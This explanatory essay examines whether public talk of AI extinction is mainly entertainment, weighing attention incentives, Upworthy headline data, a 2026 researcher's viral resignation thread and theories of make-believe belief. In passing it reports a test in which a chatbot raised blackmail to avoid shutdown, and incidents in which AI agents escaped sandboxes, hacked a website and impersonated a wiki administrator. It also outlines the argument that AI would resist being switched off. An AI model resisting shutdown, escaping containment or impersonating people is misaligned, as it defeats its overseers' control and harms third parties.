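# Is Talk of AI Extinction Mainly Entertainment? Public Scepticism, the Arguments and the Survey Evidence

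## What does it mean to call AI extinction talk entertainment?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Existential risk is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world where people survive but never again make any important decisions. Specialists have discussed such dangers since the 1960s. The public discussion is much more recent and takes place in podcasts, television interviews, bestselling books and posts on X. "Extinction talk" here means this public discussion, as distinct from the technical research.

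Many people distrust talk of AI extinction. They suspect that it spreads because it is gripping, that its audience enjoys it more than they believe it, that it borrows its plots from films, or that it helps to sell AI. These suspicions are about how the debate works, and proving all of them would not show whether AI is dangerous.

### The argument, and how it reached a mass audience

The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with AI companies' attempts to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including science, planning, persuasion and writing software. Engineers train such a system by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing in its goals line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what it will pursue. Its goals may therefore differ from ours. More resources help with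 nearly any goal, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing, so it would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. People would try to stop it and fail, much as a club chess player loses to a strong program without being able to predict the winning move. Everyone could then die because the system's projects used up what humans need to live, even if it had no malice towards them.

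For years AI extinction was a topic for specialists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom covered it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). It reached the wider public after 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", together with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven, in an article reposted by OODA Loop, remarked that the conversation had moved in six months from chatbots writing sea shanties to human extinction. Politicians took up the subject too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going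 rogue?*, found an echo of the statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the New York Times bestseller list. But by March 2026 people had moved on from the subject to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Extinction returned to the headlines in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within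 the next decade above 10%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Insiders call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The notation probably started in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it became common in 2023. The word "doom" is vague. Hubinger gave an event and a deadline, but many people give neither, and the probability can depend heavily on which event they mean. Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave a roughly 50% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Both figures assume that somebody builds powerful AI. Published values run from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above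 95% (Yudkowsky), and some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, similarly complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

### Three kinds of doubt

Someone who dismisses talk of AI extinction as entertainment may doubt the risk, the speakers or the value of the debate. These doubts often occur together, but assessing each one requires different evidence.

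People who doubt the risk of AI extinction dispute the steps of the argument for it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes three steps: an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace; the superintelligence that results; and lethal misalignment, a fatal mismatch between its goals and human ones. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, doubts the intelligence explosion. He grants that AI tools speed up AI research, but argues that people still have to build the models and decide who gets which resources, and that systems that are superhuman at mathematics remain weak at intuition and creativity. He considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but thinks biological risks and attacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate.

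Some sceptics think the speakers are lying, while others think they are sincere but badly placed to know. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, is dismayed at how little anyone asked where the September claims came from. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. A few weeks earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) had gone further and argued that working in the industry makes a commentator less reliable. Lambert partly agrees. He describes a "religious energy" at the big labs that distorts their employees' forecasts, though he has no doubt that Coxon acted in good faith.

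The third doubt is about whether the conversation is worth having. Late in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked the guests at a forum on AI for their p(doom). *The AI Con*, by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, opens with the scene, and in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* Hanna said Schumer had asked the wrong question. People already suffer from fake pornography made with AI, from automated targeting in war and from software that judges students' exams, and she wants senators to ask about those instead. Her objection would keep some force even if the right answer to Schumer were well above zero, because a legislature has limited time.

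The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the risk and criticises the debate, but gives the speaker qualified support. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells a worried television presenter to forget about extinction by 2030. He also defends Coxon against people who were smearing him, and values Coxon's posts for what they show about opinion inside the labs. But he thinks the constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made matters worse. Lambert, who thinks it harmful to throw out the whole discussion merely because the disasters have not happened yet, would differ with him mainly on the debate.

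### Four claims inside one charge

Calling AI extinction talk entertainment combines at least four accusations, though people tend to treat them as one. Good evidence for one of them may give no support to another.

The claim about attention starts from the fact that many people issue warnings about AI, but feeds, editors and podcast hosts pass on only a few. If they pass on whatever holds an audience, the public hears a skewed sample, even if every speaker is honest. Statisticians call this a selection effect. The reward that drives it, in views, subscribers, donations or influence, is an attention incentive. Lambert's account of September 2026 is roughly that people had been "striking matches for years", and one of the most extreme versions finally caught because fear sells. To establish the claim, one would need evidence that extinction warnings spread further than warnings about, say,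 cyber attacks from equally credible people. Evidence that speakers sharpen their message once the rewards come in would be stronger still.

If extinction talk spread in response to events, that would count against the claim that it is entertainment. Lambert's own account partly supports this, since he thinks an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, had already created the conditions for it to spread. The story was also just as frightening in March 2026, when people had stopped telling it, so its ability to hold an audience cannot fully explain why it spread in September.

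Calling extinction talk entertainment can also express a suspicion that its audience is engaged in make-believe. When Heaven asked why people were talking about existential risk, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, compared it to ghost stories. People shiver at a ghost story but still walk home in the dark. Make-believe in this sense is absorption that feels like belief but does not guide what people look up or do, and the philosopher Neil Levy has argued along these lines about AI doom. If the suspicion is right, people who profess a high p(doom) would plan their pensions, careers and votes just as everyone else does, and would lose interest in evidence that isn't thrilling. Sacrifices made because of the risk would be evidence against the suspicion.

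The gap between professed belief and action is easy to misread, though, because a person who can do nothing about a danger will do nothing whether or not she believes in it. In Coxon's account, as Stanciuc relates it, lab researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. A fair test would compare the inaction of professed believers with how people respond to dangers that nobody thinks are made up.

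Another complaint is that extinction scenarios resemble fiction. Ball thinks the industry has drawn on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, and Bender has called the scenarios fan fiction. Hanna likens *AI 2027*, a much-read 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, to a choose-your-own-adventure book with two endings, in one of which everyone dies. Narrative form by itself proves little, since fire drills also follow a story. Critics would need to show that the story makes steps persuasive that the argument can't justify. Evidence of this would include features that make good cinema but that no premise requires, such as a machine that hates people or a hero who reaches the plug in time. A scenario is more credible if each step rests on a stated reason that a critic can attack without mentioning a film, and more credible still if its early steps have come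 true. The bare argument for extinction does fairly well on this test because it lacks the usual features of a thriller. Its machine is indifferent to people, and humans lose by a move that nobody can describe.

The claim that extinction warnings are advertising has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, companies warn of extinction in order to sell AI. Richard Seymour comes close to this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he takes insiders' warnings to mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, takes the weak reading in *AI “might kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He allows that the risk may be real, but argues that the warnings help sell AI "intentional or not", because a technology that can wipe out civilisation should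 also be able to handle email.

Internal documents, or warnings that cluster before funding rounds, would support the strong reading. The weak reading requires only that investors or customers respond to the warnings by paying more. Evidence that the warnings drive customers away or lead to regulation of the company would count against both. Anyone who holds the strong reading must also explain why people with nothing to sell issue the same warnings. The 2023 statement provides some evidence for each side. Chief executives of AI companies signed it, but so did professors who study pandemics and climate change, and Meta's leaders did not, although they had their own AI to promote. Serazio's research is also some evidence against the strong reading. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies seem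 to use their commercials to promise help with tasks such as book clubs and fan letters, though they may pitch AI differently to investors.

### What it takes for a debate to exist because it entertains

Critics often say that the *function* of extinction talk is to entertain, or to sell. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) distinguishes a role function, which is what something does in a particular setting, from a proper function, which is the reason it exists. In the paper's example, somebody uses a knife to tighten a loose screw. Tightening screws is now the knife's role function, but it is not why anyone made that knife or why people keep making knives. Showing that something has a proper function requires a history of selection or reinforcement in which performing that function led to more things of the same kind.

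Entertainment is one of extinction talk's role functions, as when people listen to a long podcast about the end of the world to pass a commute. But that doesn't show that the talk exists because it entertains. The claims about attention and advertising propose a process that could explain its existence, in which versions that hold an audience or bring in money get repeated and duller ones disappear, without anyone having to intend it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa hold that designers' intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a proper function, so Serazio's "intentional or not" is a coherent position. By the same reasoning, finding one cynical executive would not show that the debate as a whole exists to sell AI. The make-believe claim describes what an audience does with the talk but doesn't explain how the talk came about.

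An entertaining account can also be accurate. A newspaper report of a shipwreck can be gripping and correct in every detail. Two British reviewers enjoyed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but came to different views of its argument. Ian Leslie, in The Observer, found the book "a lot of fun" but was not convinced that superintelligence would probably wipe us out. Tom Whipple, in The Times, compared its storytelling to a thriller and found its claims credible.

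### When a speaker's motive is evidence

Even if extinction talk owes its reach to thrills or money, the risk could still be real. Judging a claim false because of where it came from or why someone says it is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring, according to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, and chemists had to test the idea like any other.

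Motives do matter for testimony, because a witness asks to be trusted, and the witness's honesty, position and interests all bear on how much trust to give. An argument's premises and reasoning can be checked by others, so a valid argument is still valid when a liar makes it. Extinction talk includes both testimony and argument. The outline argument about goals and resources can be judged without regard to who profits from it. Hubinger's "above 10%" is a personal estimate, so it is fair to ask how good his past forecasts were and what his employer stands to gain. Marcus sorts Coxon's statements in much this way. After about three years inside two labs, Coxon can testify to what his colleagues think. On some other points he speaks outside his expertise, and Marcus complains that the media too rarely mark the difference.

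Even with testimony, it is easier to show that a speaker could gain than to show that the gain shaped what he said, and critics often show only the first. Speakers can also have interests on either side. A company can profit from reassuring its customers, and a researcher who gives up a good salary to issue a warning is speaking against at least one of his own interests. How much a speaker's interests should count depends on what other evidence there is. The independent evidence that smoking causes cancer is so strong that nobody needs to care who said it first, or why. Nobody has evidence of that quality about superintelligence, in either direction, and most people who hold a view on it are relying on what someone else told them. They have good reason to ask whether they would have been told the same thing if it were false.

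## Do attention incentives decide which AI warnings people hear?

People issue many differently worded warnings about AI, but feeds, editors and podcast hosts pass on only some of them, and a bias towards the gripping ones can grow over time. When audiences click on, watch or share a warning, the software that orders a feed shows it to more people. Creators see which of their items did well and make the next one similar, and other creators copy them. After a few rounds, the message in circulation may be much more vivid than the research it started from.

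Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, has described this happening to one of his own videos, according to an April 2026 Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The video covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing a shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped at first, then got 10 million views after Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". He had found a basis for the new word deep in Anthropic's own research paper, but the change turned a minor detail into the headline. He has since moved away from industry news towards stories, some of them about how a superhuman AI might take over the world, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". He was speaking on a panel in Berkeley to creators who had come for advice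 on covering AI catastrophe and might copy his approach.

This is a single case, and the only account of it comes from Spartz. Videos sometimes become popular late for reasons unrelated to their titles. Measuring the effect of the word "murder" would have required showing viewers either the old title or the new one at random.

### What headline experiments found

The news site Upworthy, which started in 2012 and grew very fast on clickbait, ran experiments of that kind for years. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. Staff chose the most promising, typically about four, showed them at random to visitors and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed the records from January 2013 to April 2015. They started with 22,743 experiments and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the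 same story. These experiments included 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw about 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes, and the average click rate was only 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring in about three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. The effect is small, but it could add up for an editor who makes the same choice every day. The analysis looks solid. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two research groups separately submitted papers on the same Upworthy data in the same week, with almost identical results, then decided to publish together.

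But negativity is only part of what gets a headline clicked. In one experiment, Upworthy tested four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. All four contained a negative word, such as "crushed" or "troubling", yet the best got two-thirds more clicks than the worst. The gap between "blackmail" and "murder" may be similar, since both words are negative and a simple count of negative words would probably score the two titles alike.

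Robertson and colleagues also predicted, before they had access to the main data, that words for fear, anger and sadness would each increase clicks. Words for sadness did, but when the share of fear words in a headline rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between headlines), the odds of a click fell by 0.7%. Words for anger made no clear difference, although headlines that expressed outrage or disapproval did get more clicks in an exploratory analysis.

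The result for fear counts against the idea that extinction talk spreads simply because it is frightening, but doesn't refute it, because people click in private and share in public. Robertson and colleagues note that much earlier research links fear and anger to sharing, and they suggest that people consider their reputation and their group when they share. Fear could therefore matter more on X, where posts travel by reposting, than on a news site's front page. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* describes how sharing could also affect newsrooms. If people prefer to share gloomier articles, social media fills up with gloomy news, and journalists have a reason to write more of it. The older evidence is mixed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* reviews evidence that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones, but also evidence that people favour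 positive language and that Twitter carried more positive feeling than negative.

All of this is weak evidence about AI warnings. The Upworthy tests compared headlines for the same story, so they help to explain why a creator would retitle a video about blackmail. They can't show whether a story about extinction gets more attention than one about, say, cyber attacks. The researchers also measured fear with a dictionary that scores words one at a time, so it could miss a sentence that says something terrifying in calm words.

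### Paying for an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligence, pays to reach viewers, which suggests that frightening messages do not spread by themselves. The Post reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The difference was presumably the hosts, who already had large audiences and knew how to keep them watching.

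Presentation still matters in these arrangements, as the title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" shows. But the sponsor pays to put the message in front of people who had shown little sign of seeking it out. The AI warnings the public hears therefore depend partly on what funders choose to pay for, a different distortion from the one critics usually have in mind.

Other funders work on a modest scale. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's impact on society. The videos didn't have to be about extinction. Automation at work also counted, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI through work and jobs. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, has paid for 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in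 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Over the previous decade, according to the Post, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

Sponsorship can mislead viewers about how many people have independently become worried. Someone who sees five alarming videos in a month may conclude that five creators are worried, even if one organisation paid for several of the videos. Sponsored creators may not share the worry. Green told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously.

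Campaigners reply that they have to go where the public is. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, speaks of a "massive awareness gap" and says that creators are now a big source of people's information, including his own. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told the Berkeley audience that outsiders don't understand the field's technical vocabulary. When he instead told strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", they wanted to hear more. This seems a fair defence of using YouTube, and health departments hire popular presenters for the same reason. It is less useful to a creator who has to choose between the title that best describes a piece of research and the one that will get the most views.

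### Jacob Coxon's thread

No warning about AI has spread as widely as the one Jacob Coxon posted on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. In seven posts, Coxon, who was 27, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Two days later, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) put the views at over 150 million. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and fewer than one view in 200 led to a like. Even so, the message reached well beyond the usual readers. Forlini, who covers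 AI for Fortune, heard about it from an arts reporter in a group chat where nobody else wrote about technology, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

Coxon had arranged some of the attention. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his thread, according to Pearl's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), and paddo says the story came out 18 minutes before the thread. Interviews with Wired, Time and Axios followed almost at once. He also spoke to CBS News, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), and a screenshot in Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) shows him on Anderson Cooper's CNN programme. Wikipedia had an article about him within a day.

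Some sceptics concluded that the whole episode was a campaign. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports that the researcher Parker Thayer examined the first minutes after the thread appeared, when reactions strongly affect how widely X shows a post. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who expect an AI catastrophe had boosted it. He linked them to funding networks around two Anthropic investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and saw the beginning of a "well-funded PR operation" for regulation by Democrats. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied that "this psy op" had been prepared long before and that Coxon had only set it off. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also described an orchestrated media strategy, although he thought Coxon's fear was sincere. Later in September the outlet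 Pirate Wires, relying entirely on unnamed sources, claimed that a public relations firm had booked the interviews, although Coxon had said he was not working with outside organisations. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the claim on a forum under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

Lambert calls what happened "opportunistic media coordination". He suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plan in advance and asked them to spread the word, which is normal practice, and that most politicians then joined in because the issue was rising. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, also happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert concludes that there was no grand plan because nobody involved seems to have expected anything on this scale. The known coordination also looks too small to explain the thread's 169 million views, a number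 almost no announcement reaches. paddo counts three AI policy accounts that quoted the thread within 15 minutes, which campaigners can arrange for almost any announcement.

Critics also attacked Coxon's credentials. His first post mentioned three years of research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", but he spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, cites a report that he had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. paddo says four months, but gives a July start date in the same passage, which implies ten weeks or less. On any of these figures, he had little time to learn how Anthropic worked, and he had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he left. His long stay at OpenAI is not disputed. Still, feeds and news programmes gave him a far bigger audience than more senior people had received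 for similar warnings, so they were not selecting for seniority.

Coxon's warning also reached people without supporting documents. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of negligence, and that a message without them was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

Coverage of the seven-part thread also strongly supports the attention claim, because it repeated the most frightening sentence and left out the proposal. Pearl thought the crux of Coxon's message was that the race between companies could produce an AI nobody can control. In the sixth post, Coxon wrote that a solution might need costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But the headlines drew on another post, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's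 *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced it, a fraction of the first post's total, yet Comic Sands put the line in its title and Fortune used a version of it in its headline. Forlini's article criticised Coxon for suggesting no new legislation and did not mention the possible ban.

It is harder to say what Coxon himself stood to gain. He left about two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest, so a higher share price would not have made him richer. But he told Wired that he might go into "independent commentary", where an audience is very valuable. Neither fact is enough to establish why he resigned.

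### Why this warning spread and earlier ones did not

Better-known people had said the same thing before Coxon, but none had nearly as much effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier safety-related departures or joint statements from leading AI companies since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies urged the US government, in an open letter, to back tools for deliberately pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among those who signed.

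If fear alone made warnings spread, Leike's and Sharma's should have spread too. The three warnings were worded differently, however. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but its best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about management. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" but was less blunt about who would die and when. Coxon's wording was more vivid than either, which may explain some of the difference, as the attention claim predicts. Wording seems unlikely to account for a 28-fold gap over Leike, though, since blunt predictions of extinction had been available for years, including in a bestselling book.

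Lambert compares people warning about AI to people striking matches, and he explains the spread of their warnings by both timing and fear. Earlier warnings went out because the ground was damp, by which he means that the public was indifferent. The ground dried during 2026, as AI systems achieved more and caused more trouble, and people outside the industry began to think they should care. In Lambert's view, fear then spread the warnings because it is "the simplest story" and people cannot look away from it. Coxon, in this account, gave a warning without knowing how receptive the public had become.

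Coxon also told Wired that it was basically a matter of timing, and pointed to recent cases in which AI agents had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test them. In the best known, OpenAI's agents hacked the website of Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) lists three major incidents of this kind. In another of them, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board for solving tasks together, and imitated an administrator's username by replacing one Latin letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Forlini adds worries about data centres and jobs, which have nothing to do with extinction but may have made people readier to believe the worst of AI companies. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) says the public's fear was new, though the message was old.

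paddo disagrees about the cause. He thinks the thread spread because people still employed at the labs publicly agreed with it, which had not happened after earlier resignations. This may well have kept the story going and helped it into serious newspapers. It fits with the timing explanation too, since the same incidents that alarmed the public could have made colleagues more willing to speak.

Lambert's claim about events is better supported than his claim about fear. The incidents did happen shortly before the thread, and they distinguish September from February, when Sharma's warning got little attention. For the claim that fear sells, Lambert appeals to human nature and gives no measurements, and the Upworthy result for fear words is somewhat against him. A reasonable guess is that the appetite for frightening stories is fairly constant and helps to decide which version of a warning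 spreads once people are paying attention, while events have more influence on when they pay attention.

### Attention for the sceptics

Debunkers also have an audience. Ball's essay against the extinction story appeared in Prospect, and Tenbarge told her newsletter subscribers within four days of the thread that they need not panic. Coxon's critics on X had large followings, and Musk had the largest. This side has money too. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back well-funded super PACs (American political spending groups) that have accused "doomers" of holding back American progress.

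Anyone who dismisses a warning because its author gained attention from it should be equally sceptical of the rebuttal. Tenbarge's article is reassuring, but its subtitle is about a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", so it may benefit from the same preference for bad news as the warnings do. Plain reassurance probably gets less attention, given that positive words reduced Upworthy's clicks. A middle position may do even worse. Moody argues that "rogue" is a misleading word for AI agents, handy for clickbait, but also that some of what the agents did is worrying. That position takes two steps to explain, and neither camp has much reason to share it.

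This evidence doesn't show that the two sides get equal exposure. Nobody has published a count of the views that rebuttals received in September to compare with Coxon's 169 million.

### What a viral warning is evidence of

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of extinction from AI is high, and then sees a warning about it go viral. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, how much she should change her mind depends on how much more likely the warning was to go viral if the risk is high than if it is low. Say the probabilities are 90% and 80%, because a gripping warning spreads almost as well when it is wrong. Her estimate should then rise from 10% to about 11%.

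Imagine 1,000 situations like hers. The risk is high in 100 of them, and the warning goes viral in 90 of those. The risk is low in the other 900, and the warning goes viral in 720 of those. The risk is therefore high in 90 of the 810 situations where she sees a viral warning, or about 11%, so seeing the warning raises her estimate of the chance that the risk is high by roughly one percentage point.

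These numbers are made up, and both probabilities are much too high for real warnings, most of which hardly anyone sees. Lowering them to 0.09 and 0.08 would still give 11%, because only the ratio between them matters. The lower figures do change the result when a warning fails to spread. With 0.9 and 0.8, failure is half as likely if the risk is high, so it should lower her estimate from 10% to about 5%. With 0.09 and 0.08, failure is likely either way, and her estimate should fall only to 9.9%. Real warnings are closer to the second case, so the small audience for Sharma's warning in February was not much of a reason to feel safe.

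If popularity tracked danger more closely, so that warnings were three times as likely to go viral when the risk is high, her 10% would become 25%. Someone who thinks the public responds mainly to real incidents could defend a ratio like that, while someone who thinks it responds mainly to good storytelling would put the ratio close to one. The history of the Coxon thread suggests that both play a part, so there is plenty of room to disagree about the ratio.

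Counting one warning many times is a much bigger mistake. If she sees twenty people share Coxon's thread and treats each share as a new, independent warning with the original 0.9 and 0.8, her estimate will rise from 10% to 54%, even though twenty shares of the same post give her hardly more information than one.

All this concerns only a warning's popularity, and sharing a warning doesn't make its arguments any better or worse. If the warning reports an event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a reader can ask what that event shows about people's ability to control AI. Once she has taken the break-in into account, she should give even less weight to the popularity of a thread that spread partly because of it. When Anthropic's Evan Hubinger backed Coxon, he gave outsiders information about opinion inside the company, which would have been just as useful if forty people had seen it.

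## Do people who say AI may end humanity believe it?

Sharing a warning takes almost no effort, so the enormous reach of Coxon's thread is weak evidence of how many people believed it. Some of those who shared it may have enjoyed the fright, as people enjoy a horror film, while others were sincere. In June 2024, two years before the thread, the philosopher Neil Levy proposed two signs that help tell the two groups apart.

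### Levy's argument

Levy remarks in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that nobody watches a true crime series on Netflix to be informed, and that people follow the news partly for entertainment too. Fact and fiction can then blur. Levy suspects that few viewers of the History Channel series *Ancient Aliens* were tempted to believe any of it. Some watched as amused sceptics, while others became so absorbed that they might have said they believed it, although they were really playing make-believe.

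One sign of make-believe is indifference to the quality of evidence. Not seeing offhand how anyone could have built the pyramids is a poor reason to think aliens did, and Levy thinks people who argue this way don't really care whether their theory is true. The other sign is inaction. People who say they are convinced of a bizarre conspiracy rarely do more about it than post on social media.

Levy's main example of inaction is the supposed Maya apocalypse. By his account, an Ipsos poll in May 2012 found that one in seven people around the world believed the end was near, and 8% named December 2012, when the Maya calendar resets. Yet few people seem to have lost sleep, made sure to visit their loved ones or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Levy concludes that those who told the pollsters they believed it didn't really believe it.

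Levy contrasts them with climate scientists, who hold their evidence to an even higher standard than is usual in science because well-funded sceptics are looking for mistakes. These scientists also show anxiety about the future, and some have decided not to have children. Levy suspects that part of the public enjoys predictions of climate breakdown much as others enjoyed the Maya prophecy, and he thinks the same is probably true of some people who embrace p(doom). He says it is "probably too soon to judge" whether the AI experts are true believers responding to good evidence.

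People can make sacrifices for a belief and still be wrong, so their sacrifices are evidence only that they are sincere. Levy mentions the Millerites, a nineteenth-century American movement that expected the world to end. A few of them reportedly abandoned their businesses.

### How play can pass for belief

The theory behind the essay comes from Levy's *Conspiracy theories as serious play*, which argues that many people who endorse conspiracy theories are immersed in a game without realising it. Such theories have good plots, set underdogs against the powerful and offer puzzles. The anonymous source behind QAnon, a theory alleging child abuse by senior Democrats, published cryptic messages for followers to decode, and Levy can see no reason for the codes except to give people something to solve together. *QAnon, Crosswords, and Knowledge-Based Videogames* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out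 that even someone who believes none of it can enjoy playing along.

Players normally know that they are playing. A child who pretends that a lump of play dough is a cookie notices the difference when she bites it. Conspiracy theories offer no such test, because they predict that the authorities will deny everything and that newspapers will look just as they do now. Friends online also keep the game going. A player can therefore forget that she is imagining things.

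Neil Van Leeuwen, a philosopher at Georgia State University, developed a related theory about religion in his book *Religion as Make-Believe*, which Eric Schwitzgebel reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In Schwitzgebel's summary, an ordinary belief, such as the belief that there is beer in the fridge, has four features. You can't help believing it once you have seen the beer, and you stop believing it if you find the shelf empty. It guides whatever you do that involves the beer, and it shapes what you imagine, such as a guest opening the door and noticing the bottles. Van Leeuwen thinks many religious commitments have none of these features. He thinks people choose them, keep them whatever the evidence, act on them mainly in religious settings and don't let them govern the rest of their thinking. He calls such an attitude a religious credence, and thinks its function is to mark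 membership of a group.

Fun matters much less in this account than in Levy's, since few people listen to sermons for excitement. But the part about groups could apply to AI. Van Leeuwen (2026), in *The wide angle*, suggests that claims which evidence should settle, such as whether humans are changing the climate, can become badges of identity. A p(doom) could become one too, whether it is a sceptic's 0.01% or someone else's 95%. The sign would be that the person never changes the number, whatever AI systems do or fail to do.

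Daily life looks the same whether the risk of extinction is 20% or zero, so, as with Levy's conspiracy theories, everyday experience won't correct anyone who is fantasising about it. Unlike those theories, though, the case for AI risk doesn't imply that the evidence will be hidden. AI companies publish alarming test results about their own products, and anyone who forecasts extinction by 2030 will be clearly wrong if people are still alive in 2031.

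### The general audience

The public seems to do badly on evidence, since people spread Coxon's thread even though it contained no documents. But Levy (2024) argues in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that relying on someone else's word is not in itself a sign of make-believe. "Shmelief" is his word for an imagining that a person mistakes for a belief. Most of us can't read an X-ray, but our beliefs about our own bones are still genuine when they come from a doctor. A reader who takes Geoffrey Hinton's word about AI is doing much the same.

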